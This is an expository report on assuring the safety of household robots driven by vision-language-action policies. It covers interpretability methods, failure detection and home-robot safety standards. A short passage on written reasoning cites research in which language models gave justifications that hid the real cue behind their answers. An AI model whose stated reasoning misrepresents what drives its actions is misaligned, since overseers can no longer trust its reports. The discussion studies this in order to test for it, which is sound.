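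### Interpretable models or measured outcomes

Some researchers think explaining an opaque model is the wrong goal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that people can understand directly. A separate model built to explain an opaque one cannot match it perfectly, because then the opaque model would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even when they agree, they may rely on different information. In one example, maps of the image areas that a classifier relied on looked essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

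Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

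The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts two of his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showing that the drugs worked were enough to justify prescribing them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a similar view of algorithms, *computational reliabilism*, which holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if most of them are trustworthy.

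In reviewing this debate, *Data over dialogue* (2025) notes that human minds are opaque too. A driving examiner watches how a candidate drives but never learns what happens in the candidate's brain. It seems inconsistent to demand more of a robot with a better record.

People can have reasons to want an explanation even from an accurate system. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires one when AI helps to allocate medical resources. The parents of a child injured by a robot in a kitchen might also feel entitled to an explanation, but it would not show whether the robot is safe in other kitchens.

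### Cases that no test covers

The comparison with medicines and drivers is weakest for untested cases. A household robot's policy may have new weights next month, while a lithium tablet will have the same chemistry. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the objection that drug-trial results often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a machine-learning model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. Household robot policies can similarly fail just because a camera has been moved.

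A driving test also relies on what examiners know about people. Someone who recognises pedestrians in one town will almost certainly recognise a child in a dinosaur costume in the next, because human vision generalises in ways we know from experience. Nobody has comparable experience with a policy released last month, so the same test result is weaker evidence about the policy than about a person.

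"Most of the time" can also be too low a standard. A robot that sorts eight pills a day with 99.9% accuracy will misplace one about every four months. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that reliability settles whose judgement to trust only when the system or the human expert has been shown to be more reliable. For rare injuries, showing which is more reliable could take millions of hours of operation.

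Rudin's approach has trouble with untested cases for a different reason. Its clearest successes use data with meaningful categories, such as age and previous offences, while a kitchen robot starts from pixels. Suppose a designer adds the rule "never move an object labelled medicine". An assessor can work out what the rule will do with any labelled object, even an untested one. But a neural network has to supply the label, and if it labels a pill as a sweet, the rule will let the robot move it.

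The rule is still worth having because it replaces a vague question about the policy's behaviour with a narrower one that testers can check, namely whether the network recognises medicines. It does not address hazards that nobody has named, such as the lamp cord caught around a pitcher.

Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is harder to define for images, and proposes a limited mandate under which companies could not deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. This would not currently bar VLAs from kitchens, because the leading policies on the household benchmarks are all opaque networks. It could apply to individual parts of the robot, such as a neural network that sets its speed near people, since a short formula can do the same job.

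A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are. A robot manufacturer might have to compare its VLA with a conventional program that chooses from twenty ready-made skills. If the program could handle nine requests in ten, regulators and buyers could ask whether handling the tenth justified the VLA's extra uncertainty. This requirement seems reasonable even for people who think that outcomes matter most.

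An explanation of a robot's policy may be wrong after the policy is next updated. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that tiny changes to the training data, even to their order, can affect the resulting model, so users cannot predict the final weights from the data. The manufacturer would therefore have to check the explanation again after each update, along with the test results.

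Measured outcomes are good enough evidence for frequent, minor failures such as dropped plastic cups. For a severe hazard that someone can name, an assessor should ask for a readable rule or a physical limit, plus tests of the perception it depends on. Neither approach helps much with severe hazards that nobody has thought of. The manufacturer can reduce these by restricting the robot to fewer tasks and places, though this makes the robot somewhat less useful. To justify a wider operational domain, the manufacturer would need evidence of what the policy responds to, which might come from examining the network itself.

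## Reading the inside of a learned policy

A developer can record every number that a policy computes between receiving a camera image and moving the arm. In principle, these numbers, called activations, could show whether the kitchen robot leaves the pill box alone because it contains medicine or because it is blue. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what such numbers mean and how they produce a network's output. To count as evidence in an assurance case, a finding should predict behaviour in untested situations and identify a cause of that behaviour. The assessor also needs to know what the finding leaves out and whether it still holds after the next update. Researchers have identified causes of behaviour inside VLAs several times, but their predictions of failure are still weak on real robots.

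### Turning up "slow"

A VLA processes its input in a series of layers. Part of each layer produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Training sets the vectors w, while the weights f depend on the current images and instruction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked up the words that each vector makes more likely. For example, one vector in the vision-language model underlying π0 made "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. They then chose groups of vectors whose words related to a concept such as "slow", and held the weights of those vectors at a fixed value while the policy ran. They changed nothing else, so any difference in the motion had to come from those vectors.

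In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA moved the gripper 28% further on average with the "fast" vectors turned up than with the "slow" ones turned up. Tests on a real arm used a version of π0, with ten runs per condition. Turning up "low" made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, but turning up "high" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, while a computer calculated what each steered version would have done. "Slow" produced the slowest calculated movements, and "fast" had little effect.

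Random vectors had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than steering. This is causal evidence that the steering vectors influence motion. The vectors are less useful as a safeguard, because a conventional controller can cap the arm's speed with a known failure rate. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Finding some vectors that affect speed does not show that the rest of the network has no effect on it.

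### Replaying one task in another scene

In the policy π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, generates the motion. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the expert's activations during a successful run of one task. They then showed the policy a different scene and overwrote the expert's activations with the recorded ones at every step.

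With the recorded activations, the policy reproduced the motion of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the task in the new scene in only 2.6%. If the activations had represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the policy should have looked for the cup in the new scene. Random activations of the same size left the motion no closer to one task than to the other.

They repeated the test on a real arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The table shows how often the arm carried out the other task instead of the one in its instruction.

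| Activations inserted | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 runs. It closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy uses the scene to select a stored motion tied to fixed coordinates. This would explain why small changes in object position cause so many benchmark failures.

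The conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers, leaving very little computation afterward. This is close to replaying recorded motor commands, which would also send the arm to the old position. On the real arm, they also reused the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the moved object, so the policy was using its cameras to find it. The experiment shows that the final layers contain a finished motion rather than a goal that the policy could still adapt to a new scene, but it doesn't show how much the policy used the scene to plan that motion.

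The result also varies between models. The same kind of replacement redirected SmolVLA in 52.1% of cases and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0%, so an assessor cannot assume that a finding about one VLA applies to another.

A simpler experiment in the same study is more worrying for a kitchen robot. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 simulated runs. Yet a simple classifier using the late layers of each language-following model could identify the kind of instruction given with over 99% accuracy. The information was present but had little effect on the action. Finding activations that represent "medicine" would therefore not show that they cause the policy to leave pills alone.

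### Giving features names

Researchers usually assume that each activation mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from the features. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one concept.

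*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found features for motions and objects, but also many that responded only to particular training episodes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the share is low partly because the activations for a whole camera frame were averaged before analysis.

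The MIND method analyses each part of the input separately and names features by a fixed rule. A program labels every recorded frame with facts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature keeps a name only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in runs not used to choose the name. For OpenVLA, those runs included new starting positions and a new task.

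If the gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. MIND reports an early decision to close if the "gripper closing next" feature is active while "gripper near bowl" is not.

To check that the features affect the motion, Ahmed and colleagues held them at a high value in simulation. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. For example, turning up the feature for "moving forward along x" cut the share of steps with that motion from 36% to 6%. An observer could still use a feature's name to predict what the policy was about to do, but anyone who used it to steer the robot would have sent the arm the wrong way.

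MIND also raises an alarm when the named features depart from their usual pattern. The table gives ROC-AUC scores for π0.5; random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Named features | Named features, best variant chosen in advance | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four tasks | 99.1% | – | 98.8% |
| Real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 70% | 84% | 74% |
| Real arm, stacking cups | 60% | 70% | 61% |

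SAFE compresses the policy's internal state into a single unexplained score. The simulated result suggests that developers lose little by restricting a detector to features they can name. But MIND typically raised its alarm ten steps after the failure had begun.

On the real arm, the uncertainty ranges for the main versions included 50%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to short recordings. The operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong. The best variant caught 8 of the 11 stove failures with one false alarm. With the cups, it caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first.

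The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. MIND's written notes correctly identified the type of failure in 15 of 48 simulated OpenVLA cases and in 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be scored. An investigator could use such a note as a lead and test it with altered images, but could not treat it as a finding.

### What a list of features leaves out

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a policy's activations almost perfectly and still lose information the robot needs to do its task. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 actions it plans at once, then replaced the originals with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing variation evidently included the difference between reaching for an object and letting go of it. When they kept the 50 actions separate,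 the policy continued to work.

Removing a feature also doesn't reliably show whether its concept matters. Removing one feature made no difference in 28–92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, probably because several features carried the same concept. If a developer deletes the "medicine" feature and the robot still avoids the pill box, the policy may be using a second medicine feature or responding to the color blue.

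MIND also needs its list of concepts before the analysis starts. The list covers grasping, lifting and the direction of motion. A feature could be named "cord caught around the pitcher" only if someone had already thought of that hazard and labelled examples of it.

### Which words change the action

Activation patching tests where an instruction affects a policy. The developer runs the policy twice on the same images, once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one, such as "left" changed to "right". The developer then repeats the altered run, but replaces one layer's activations with those from the correct run. If this brings the predicted action closer to the correct one, that layer carries information from the changed word.

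Each layer needs its own run, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the error:

estimated effect = (correct activation − altered activation) × slope at the altered activation

The estimate can fail when the slope changes. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 2), and a is 1 with the altered instruction and 5 with the correct one. The slope at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, but replacing 1 with 5 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 3.

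*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied both methods to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 recorded moments from simulated tasks. Reversing a direction or deleting the instruction had large effects. But replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had little more effect than replacing it with a synonym. If the same is true in a home, a robot asked for an inhaler that isn't there may pick up whatever it usually fetches.

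The fast estimate correlated strongly with true patching for GR00T N1.7 (0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089), where it sometimes had the wrong sign for reversed directions. An assessor who receives an analysis based on the estimate should therefore ask for true patching on at least some layers of the same model.

Patching is a causal test of the policy's computation, but the policy did not control a real or simulated robot in this study. Wulff and Cangelosi also measured every prediction against the original demonstration. When "left" was changed to "right" in the instruction, a larger error could mean either that the policy had correctly predicted a turn to the right or that the change had disrupted its prediction. The study shows that words affect the predicted action, but not that the policy understands them.

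### Tracing a failure to its training data

Influence functions look for the cause of a failure in the demonstrations from which the policy learned. They estimate how the policy would change if one demonstration had counted slightly more in training, without retraining it. For one step of a demonstration and one action in a later run, the estimate is

influence = −gᵀH⁻¹d

where g is the direction in which changing the weights makes that action more likely, d is the direction that increases the training error on the demonstration, and H describes how sharply the training error curves.

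*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adds up each demonstration's influence on the policy's actions over a set of runs, counting successes as +1 and failures as −1, and divides the total by the number of runs. Suppose a demonstration makes the actions in 20 successful runs more likely by a total of 2 units, and those in 5 failed runs more likely by a total of 6. Ignoring a correction for run length, the demonstration's score is (2 − 6)/25 = −0.16, so the policy would probably do better if trained without it.

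The method was tested on a real arm by retraining the policy on the demonstrations the method selected. In one task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally if not. In the training data, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. Against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and knocked that book down. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, with 25 trials of each policy.

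In another task, most demonstrations slid a bin under a shelf and the rest lifted it. When the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, sliding became unreliable and the original policy failed every time. A policy trained on demonstrations chosen with *CUPID* lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

The bookshelf case closely resembles the blue pill box problem, because an irrelevant colour had become a cue for the action. Retraining also tests the diagnosis directly, which few other methods here allow. But the researchers had built the misleading patterns into the data themselves, and a household dataset may contain thousands that nobody planned. The method also needs failures to analyse, so it is better suited to explaining why a robot dropped a glass than to predicting that it will drop one.

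*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents this approach as a form of interpretability. Its main practical limit is that scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy. It also scores demonstrations one at a time and ignores how they interact. Agia and colleagues found that demonstrations chosen using a small policy also improved π0, so scoring with a small policy could reduce the computation needed. *ATHENA* (2026) instead calculates influence for π0 itself. Both methods score only the robot demonstrations, so the scores cannot be used to trace a mistake to the web images and text from which a VLA first learned to recognise pills.

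### Reasoning written before the action

Some policies output their reasoning as text before they act, as Tang and colleagues' model does. The text is easy to read, but it may have no effect on the action. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to pick (A) for new questions, and their written justifications almost never mentioned the pattern.

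A developer can test for this by editing the text. Suppose the robot writes "The blue box contains medicine, so leave it on the table". The developer changes "medicine" to "sweets" and "leave it on the table" to "put it in the cupboard", first separately and then together, and lets the policy continue from each version. If only the second change affects the motion, the action depends on the stated plan but not on the stated reason. If neither does, the text can't be used to predict what the robot will do. Rewording the text without changing its meaning should not affect the motion.

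The developer also has to run the test the other way, replacing the blue box with a white one and checking both the action and the text. If the robot now moves the box but still writes that it contains medicine, something left out of the text is controlling the action.

There is some evidence that written reasoning can affect how real robots act. In 2024, Michał Zawalski and colleagues trained OpenVLA to write down a plan, the next step and the positions of objects before each action. This raised its success rate by 28 percentage points on difficult tasks, and people could correct the robot by changing its reasoning. But the higher success rate does not show that every stated reason affects the robot's actions, since learning to write the text may itself have improved the policy. Grant and colleagues list several such VLAs as interpretable by design, but tested none of them. Their result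 with "do not" is a reason for caution, because a policy that ignores a user's words when the scene suggests a familiar task could also ignore the reasoning it writes.

*GRAVA* (2026), a driving model, makes the last step easier to check. After writing its reasoning, it chooses one of four types of motion, such as stopping or following a curve, and sets a few numbers. A fixed formula turns these into a path. An assessor can therefore calculate the exact path the vehicle will try to follow, but would still need the editing test to find out whether the model's choice depended on its reasoning.

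### Policies that people can read

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using a policy that is readable from the start. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of tests, such as whether a person is closer than one metre, to choose an action. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained trees to copy neural networks that played versions of Pong and balanced a pole on a cart. The trees did as well as the networks, and the researchers could prove that one of them never lost a simplified version of Pong.

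Those trees received a few meaningful numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, whereas a kitchen robot starts from pixels. A tree could test whether the 40,312th number in a camera image is above 0.4, but an assessor would learn nothing from reading that test. Häon and colleagues similarly note that an earlier attempt to match parts of a robot policy to logical rules involved only a small system.

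Programs work at a higher level. In Code as Policies, a Google project tested on real robots, a language model turns a request into a short program that calls existing functions for finding and moving objects. An assessor can check that the program skips anything labelled as medicine, although a neural network usually still assigns that label. The robot is also limited to what its functions allow.

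A concept bottleneck divides a single network in the same way. The first part must express the image as named concepts, such as "blade visible" or "person within a metre", and the second part chooses the output from those concepts alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that such networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. A user can also correct a wrong concept and see the output change.

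The two parts are less separate than they look. If the first part outputs 0.63 for "blade visible" instead of yes or no, it can learn to encode information unrelated to blades in the exact value. Restricting the output to yes or no prevents this but discards detail, and moving a gripper around a glass requires positions and angles as well as categories. The second part also has no access to concepts the first part doesn't output, such as the caught cord.

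These examples are much simpler than clearing a table, so we can't infer much from them about how much performance a household policy would lose by being readable. *GRAVA* provides a hint, since it describes steady driving with a few numbers but keeps eight separate points along the path for irregular movement at low speed. Most of what an arm does on a crowded table is irregular movement at low speed. A readable program that decides which objects to move, with a learned policy for the motion, would probably lose less performance than a policy that is readable throughout.

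### Repeating the analysis after an update

Häon and colleagues compared π0 before and after further training on robot data and found that the vectors' links to words changed far less than their links to actions. This is encouraging for developers who want to reuse an analysis after an update, but they also found that a vector for "up" in one context could behave differently in another.

Swann and colleagues report that further training on small datasets increases memorisation, while larger datasets encourage general features. A monthly update based on a few hundred laundry demonstrations could therefore make the policy depend more on particular scenes.

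Part of the change in named features after an update comes from the analysis itself. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted two sparse autoencoders to the same OpenVLA weights from different random starting points, the two shared 81–83% of their named features. If a tenth of the names disappear after an update, a developer cannot tell from this alone whether the policy has changed.

Automatic naming at least makes it practical to repeat the analysis every month, since nobody has to inspect each feature by hand. The developer could keep a fixed set of recordings, including blue and white pill boxes and blue sweet tins, and check which features respond to each. If the "medicine" feature stops responding to white boxes after the laundry update, the developer should test more pill boxes on the real robot before release. The tests are still necessary if the feature does respond, because the policy may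 no longer use that feature.

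## Homes: untrained users and unlisted tasks

The main international safety standard for household robots dates from 2014, and its second edition was awaiting approval in mid-2026. Both editions cover hazards familiar from other machines, such as collisions and instability. Rules for robots that balance on two legs are less advanced, and there is still no accepted test of whether a policy makes safe decisions around a toddler.

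### What the 2014 standard asks for

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually called ISO 13482, covers "mobile servant" robots, which do chores such as clearing tables, as well as robots that assist or carry a person. The standard excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour. Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it.

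As with factory machinery, the manufacturer has to remove a hazard through design or add a protective measure before relying on warnings to users. According to BSI's guide for consumers, user information includes marked switches, weight limits and a detailed manual in the local language. A toddler can't read a manual, so the design and protective measures have to be enough to keep one safe.

The standard lacks a full set of impact limits because, when ISO published it, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury. The factory standard's contact limits are for working adults, so a manufacturer that needs a limit for a two-year-old's head would have to find the medical evidence and defend its own figure.

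ISO/TR 23482-1, a companion report to ISO 13482, describes ways to test a robot against the standard. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and may use tests that are not in the report. This flexibility is useful because a robot that never lifts anything does not need a lifting test. But two manufacturers can both comply with ISO 13482 after running different tests, so a buyer needs to see the test results as well as the claim of compliance.

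### The second edition

The second edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was still a final draft in June 2026, almost eleven months after ISO registered it for formal approval. An earlier draft, which ISO circulated for comment in 2024, removes the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. An annex links the draft's requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

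The 2014 edition covers harm to pets and property where appropriate, but the 2024 draft is mainly about human safety. The risk of a robot stepping on a cat, for example, may therefore receive less attention under the new edition unless the final text restores the older wording.

The draft has clauses on autonomous decisions and on people's awareness of the robot, each with a subsection on verification. It sets the required reliability of safety functions in much the same way as the risk graph for factory machinery does, and it has the same weakness with learned policies.

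The draft refers to an existing standard for calculating how far away a safeguard must be, given how fast people approach. A footnote requires manufacturers who use the standard to consider whether its figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children", but gives no replacement figures. An older person may walk more slowly than a factory worker but be unable to step out of the way, and a toddler may crawl out from under a table.

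### Robots that can fall on people

The 2014 edition and the factory standards contain little about robots that need power to stay upright. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap and was a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

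That leaves a home humanoid with little specific guidance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the IEEE, the engineering association. ISO 13482 directs designers to minimise the risk of overturning and falling, and refers them to wheelchair stability tests, which do not cover a machine that balances itself or takes a step to recover. The 2024 draft of the second edition has headings for instability during travel, with a load and after a collision, so that edition may be more specific.

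The average humanoid in the group's database is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid rod, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, nearly 30 times the speed limit for the small industrial robots described earlier. A real robot could soften the impact by bending its knees or putting out an arm. But limiting its motor speed would not prevent a fall, and locking its joints could leave it in an unstable pose. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler, a pet or an older person.

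They found no standard method for testing whether a robot's balance functions work well enough for safety. An hourly failure rate is a poor measure because whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on the floor, its load and its pose at that moment. The group proposes testing specific abilities instead. Testers would push a standing robot, have it walk on uneven ground and carry loads of different weights, and knock it over to measure the force of the fall.

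These tests would be a clear improvement, but a robot that passes each one separately could still fall when it has to turn, carry a pan and avoid a toy at once. The group acknowledges that there are too many combinations to test and that nobody has shown how well the results predict performance in real work. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reports that Aaron Prather, who led the group, expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would mean between March 2027 and September 2028.

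Until then, a wheeled base with a low centre of mass seems the better choice for a home with small children. It cannot climb stairs, but it stays upright when the power fails, which removes a hazard that nobody can yet test properly.

### Certification in North America

In the United States and Canada, a manufacturer can also use UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), which covers a product's robotic function and supplements the safety standards for its other functions. For example, a robot that serves chilled drinks might also have to meet a standard for refrigerators. It is less clear which standard UL 3300 would supplement for a humanoid that does any chore its owner requests.

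UL (2020) introduced the first version, which focused its evaluation on movement in several directions, fire and electric shock, people handling the robot, types of user and the robot's surroundings. Considering types of user is valuable in a home, where not everyone may have read the instructions and someone may try to climb on the robot.

It is unclear how far UL 3300 applies to private homes. In *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025), ULSE, which develops UL standards, describes robots used by or near ordinary consumers, but its examples are restaurants, grocery stores and banks. The IEEE group recommends developing UL certification specifically for residential humanoids, which suggests that it considered the existing options insufficient.

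### China's mandatory standards

China has moved faster than other countries to write standards specifically for humanoids. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, a trade-press comparison, describes a national framework that the industry ministry released in February 2026. The framework grades a robot's intelligence on five levels, and the robot keeps its grade wherever it works. The 2025 factory standard instead assesses each application. In homes, the application matters more than the grade, because a highly graded robot may be safe carrying laundry but dangerous carrying boiling water.

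In August, the ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The first six national standards followed in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. According to *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, five cover the robot's body, architecture, perception, decision-making and performance. The sixth covers simulation testing and is meant to make results reproducible.

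On 2 December, the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards. The official notice, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), allows comments until 9 December. The ministry is asking whether to start these projects, so none of the standards binds manufacturers yet. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects, which include electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, personal data, data recording and ethics.

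*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the proposed ethics standard, which is aimed partly at robots for home care and childcare. A robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance, and could switch off the robot's emotional mode with one click. Each robot would carry an identifier that nobody can alter.

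Separate guidelines from the science ministry tell developers to give people a way to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

Emotional dependence is a reasonable concern for isolated older people, and ISO standards give it less attention. But a switch for emotional behaviour does not help a robot choose a safe place for a hot pan. The data-recording standard could be more useful for physical safety if it requires manufacturers to save everything investigators need to replay an accident.

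### When the robot changes what people do

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision of ISO 13482 leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee points out that a robot changes what people do, which changes what the robot perceives and does next.

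Suppose the kitchen robot stops whenever a toddler comes close. The toddler may find this fun and start chasing the robot. Each stop follows the safety rule but also encourages the child to approach a machine that may be carrying something hot.

Lee accepts that the standard and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictability and incorrect autonomous decisions, but objects that they set no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from human-robot interaction. Restricting the robot to healthy adults in standardised rooms would make testing easier, but would also remove much of the reason to buy one.

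Lee also asks whose behaviour the standard treats as normal. A robot that predicts people's movement from how healthy adults walk may misjudge someone using a walking frame. Older adults are often the main intended users, yet Lee says the working groups do not systematically include them.

The standards documents partly address this criticism. ISO/TR 23482-1 contains test methods, and the 2024 draft includes verification under autonomous decisions. But Lee's point about binding criteria still holds, because manufacturers choose which of the ISO/TR 23482-1 tests to run. People who work on standards had already acknowledged that much was missing. Eight months before Lee's interview, Prather called the IEEE report "a starting line, not a finish line", and that report does not settle what rate of malfunction is acceptable for each use.

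*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

A standard could require evidence about how people and robots interact without specifying how every person should behave. In supervised trials, families could live with a robot that carries only a cold, empty pan, while researchers record how close the children come each week. If the distance shrinks as the children get used to the robot, a test on the first day would have underestimated the risk. A test with a dummy on a rail would also miss this change, because the dummy does not react to the robot. The trials would be slow and need careful ethical review, but they would measure the effect Lee describes.

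### Home robots and their remote operators

The market for full-size humanoids is still small. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide sales at about 7,000 in 2025, all intended for commercial or professional use. Most current applications are specialised, and many need a person to control the robot remotely.

Companies have begun selling to households too. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid priced at $20,000. Buyers could schedule a 1X employee to control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, less than half the average in the IEEE group's database, and has a soft covering, while almost all the other humanoids listed there have hard shells. Low weight and padding reduce the harm from a collision or fall regardless of how the control policy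 behaves.

A remote operator can recognise an unfamiliar object or notice that a request makes no sense, but may react too late to prevent a collision. If the video delay and the operator's reaction time add up to one second, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and a toddler running towards it at 1 metre per second would close a gap of 1.5 metres before the operator responded. The robot's own safety filter therefore has to stay active during remote control. Prather and Keller also warn that operators can become overloaded in unpredictable surroundings, and a family kitchen at dinner time fits that description.

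Remote control also complicates the safety evidence. If a manufacturer reports 100,000 hours in homes without an injury, but an operator controlled the robot for 60,000 of them, only 40,000 hours are evidence about the policy. Those hours may also have been easier, because the operator took over whenever a task looked difficult. Manufacturers should report operator-controlled and autonomous hours separately, along with how often the operator had to intervene.

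Outsiders can't easily check claims about a robot's physical safety. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which also plans to put humanoids in homes, alleged that the company's robots could fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations. Such disputes would be easier to settle if an independent laboratory measured the robots' impacts and the results were published. Parents would also learn more from those measurements than from a general statement that the robot is safe.

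### A hot pan and a toddler

Suppose a humanoid of average size is carrying a pan of hot oil from the hob when a toddler walks into the kitchen. The table shows how far the standards cover each way the child could be hurt. The entries for ISO 13482 include the 2024 draft of its second edition.

| Hazard | Coverage in standards | Most useful protection | Accepted test for a home humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
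| The robot walks into the child | ISO 13482 | A filter that keeps its distance | Partial: test methods exist, but not a full set of injury limits for toddlers |
| The robot falls on the child | General wording in ISO 13482; ISO 25785-1 covers only workplaces | A light body or a wheeled base | None |
| Oil spills as the robot walks or stops | ISO 13482 covers instability with a load | A lid and gentler braking | None |
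| The child touches the pan | Unclear for objects that the robot carries | Distance from the child | None |
| The robot does not recognise that the pan is hot | ISO 13482, under autonomous decisions | A temperature sensor | None |
| The robot puts the pan within the child's reach | ISO 13482, under autonomous decisions | A fixed list of permitted surfaces | None |
| The child follows the robot | Little specific coverage | Supervised trials with families | None |

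The collision is the easiest hazard to control, because a distance filter can prevent it if the robot detects the child. But tests with adults do not show that the robot can detect a small child behind an open dishwasher door.

The 1-metre clearance suggested earlier for hot objects is too small if the robot falls. A humanoid 1.63 metres tall can reach a child 1.6 metres from its feet when it falls, and the oil may splash further. In a kitchen 3 metres wide, a robot falling from the middle of the room could reach either wall.

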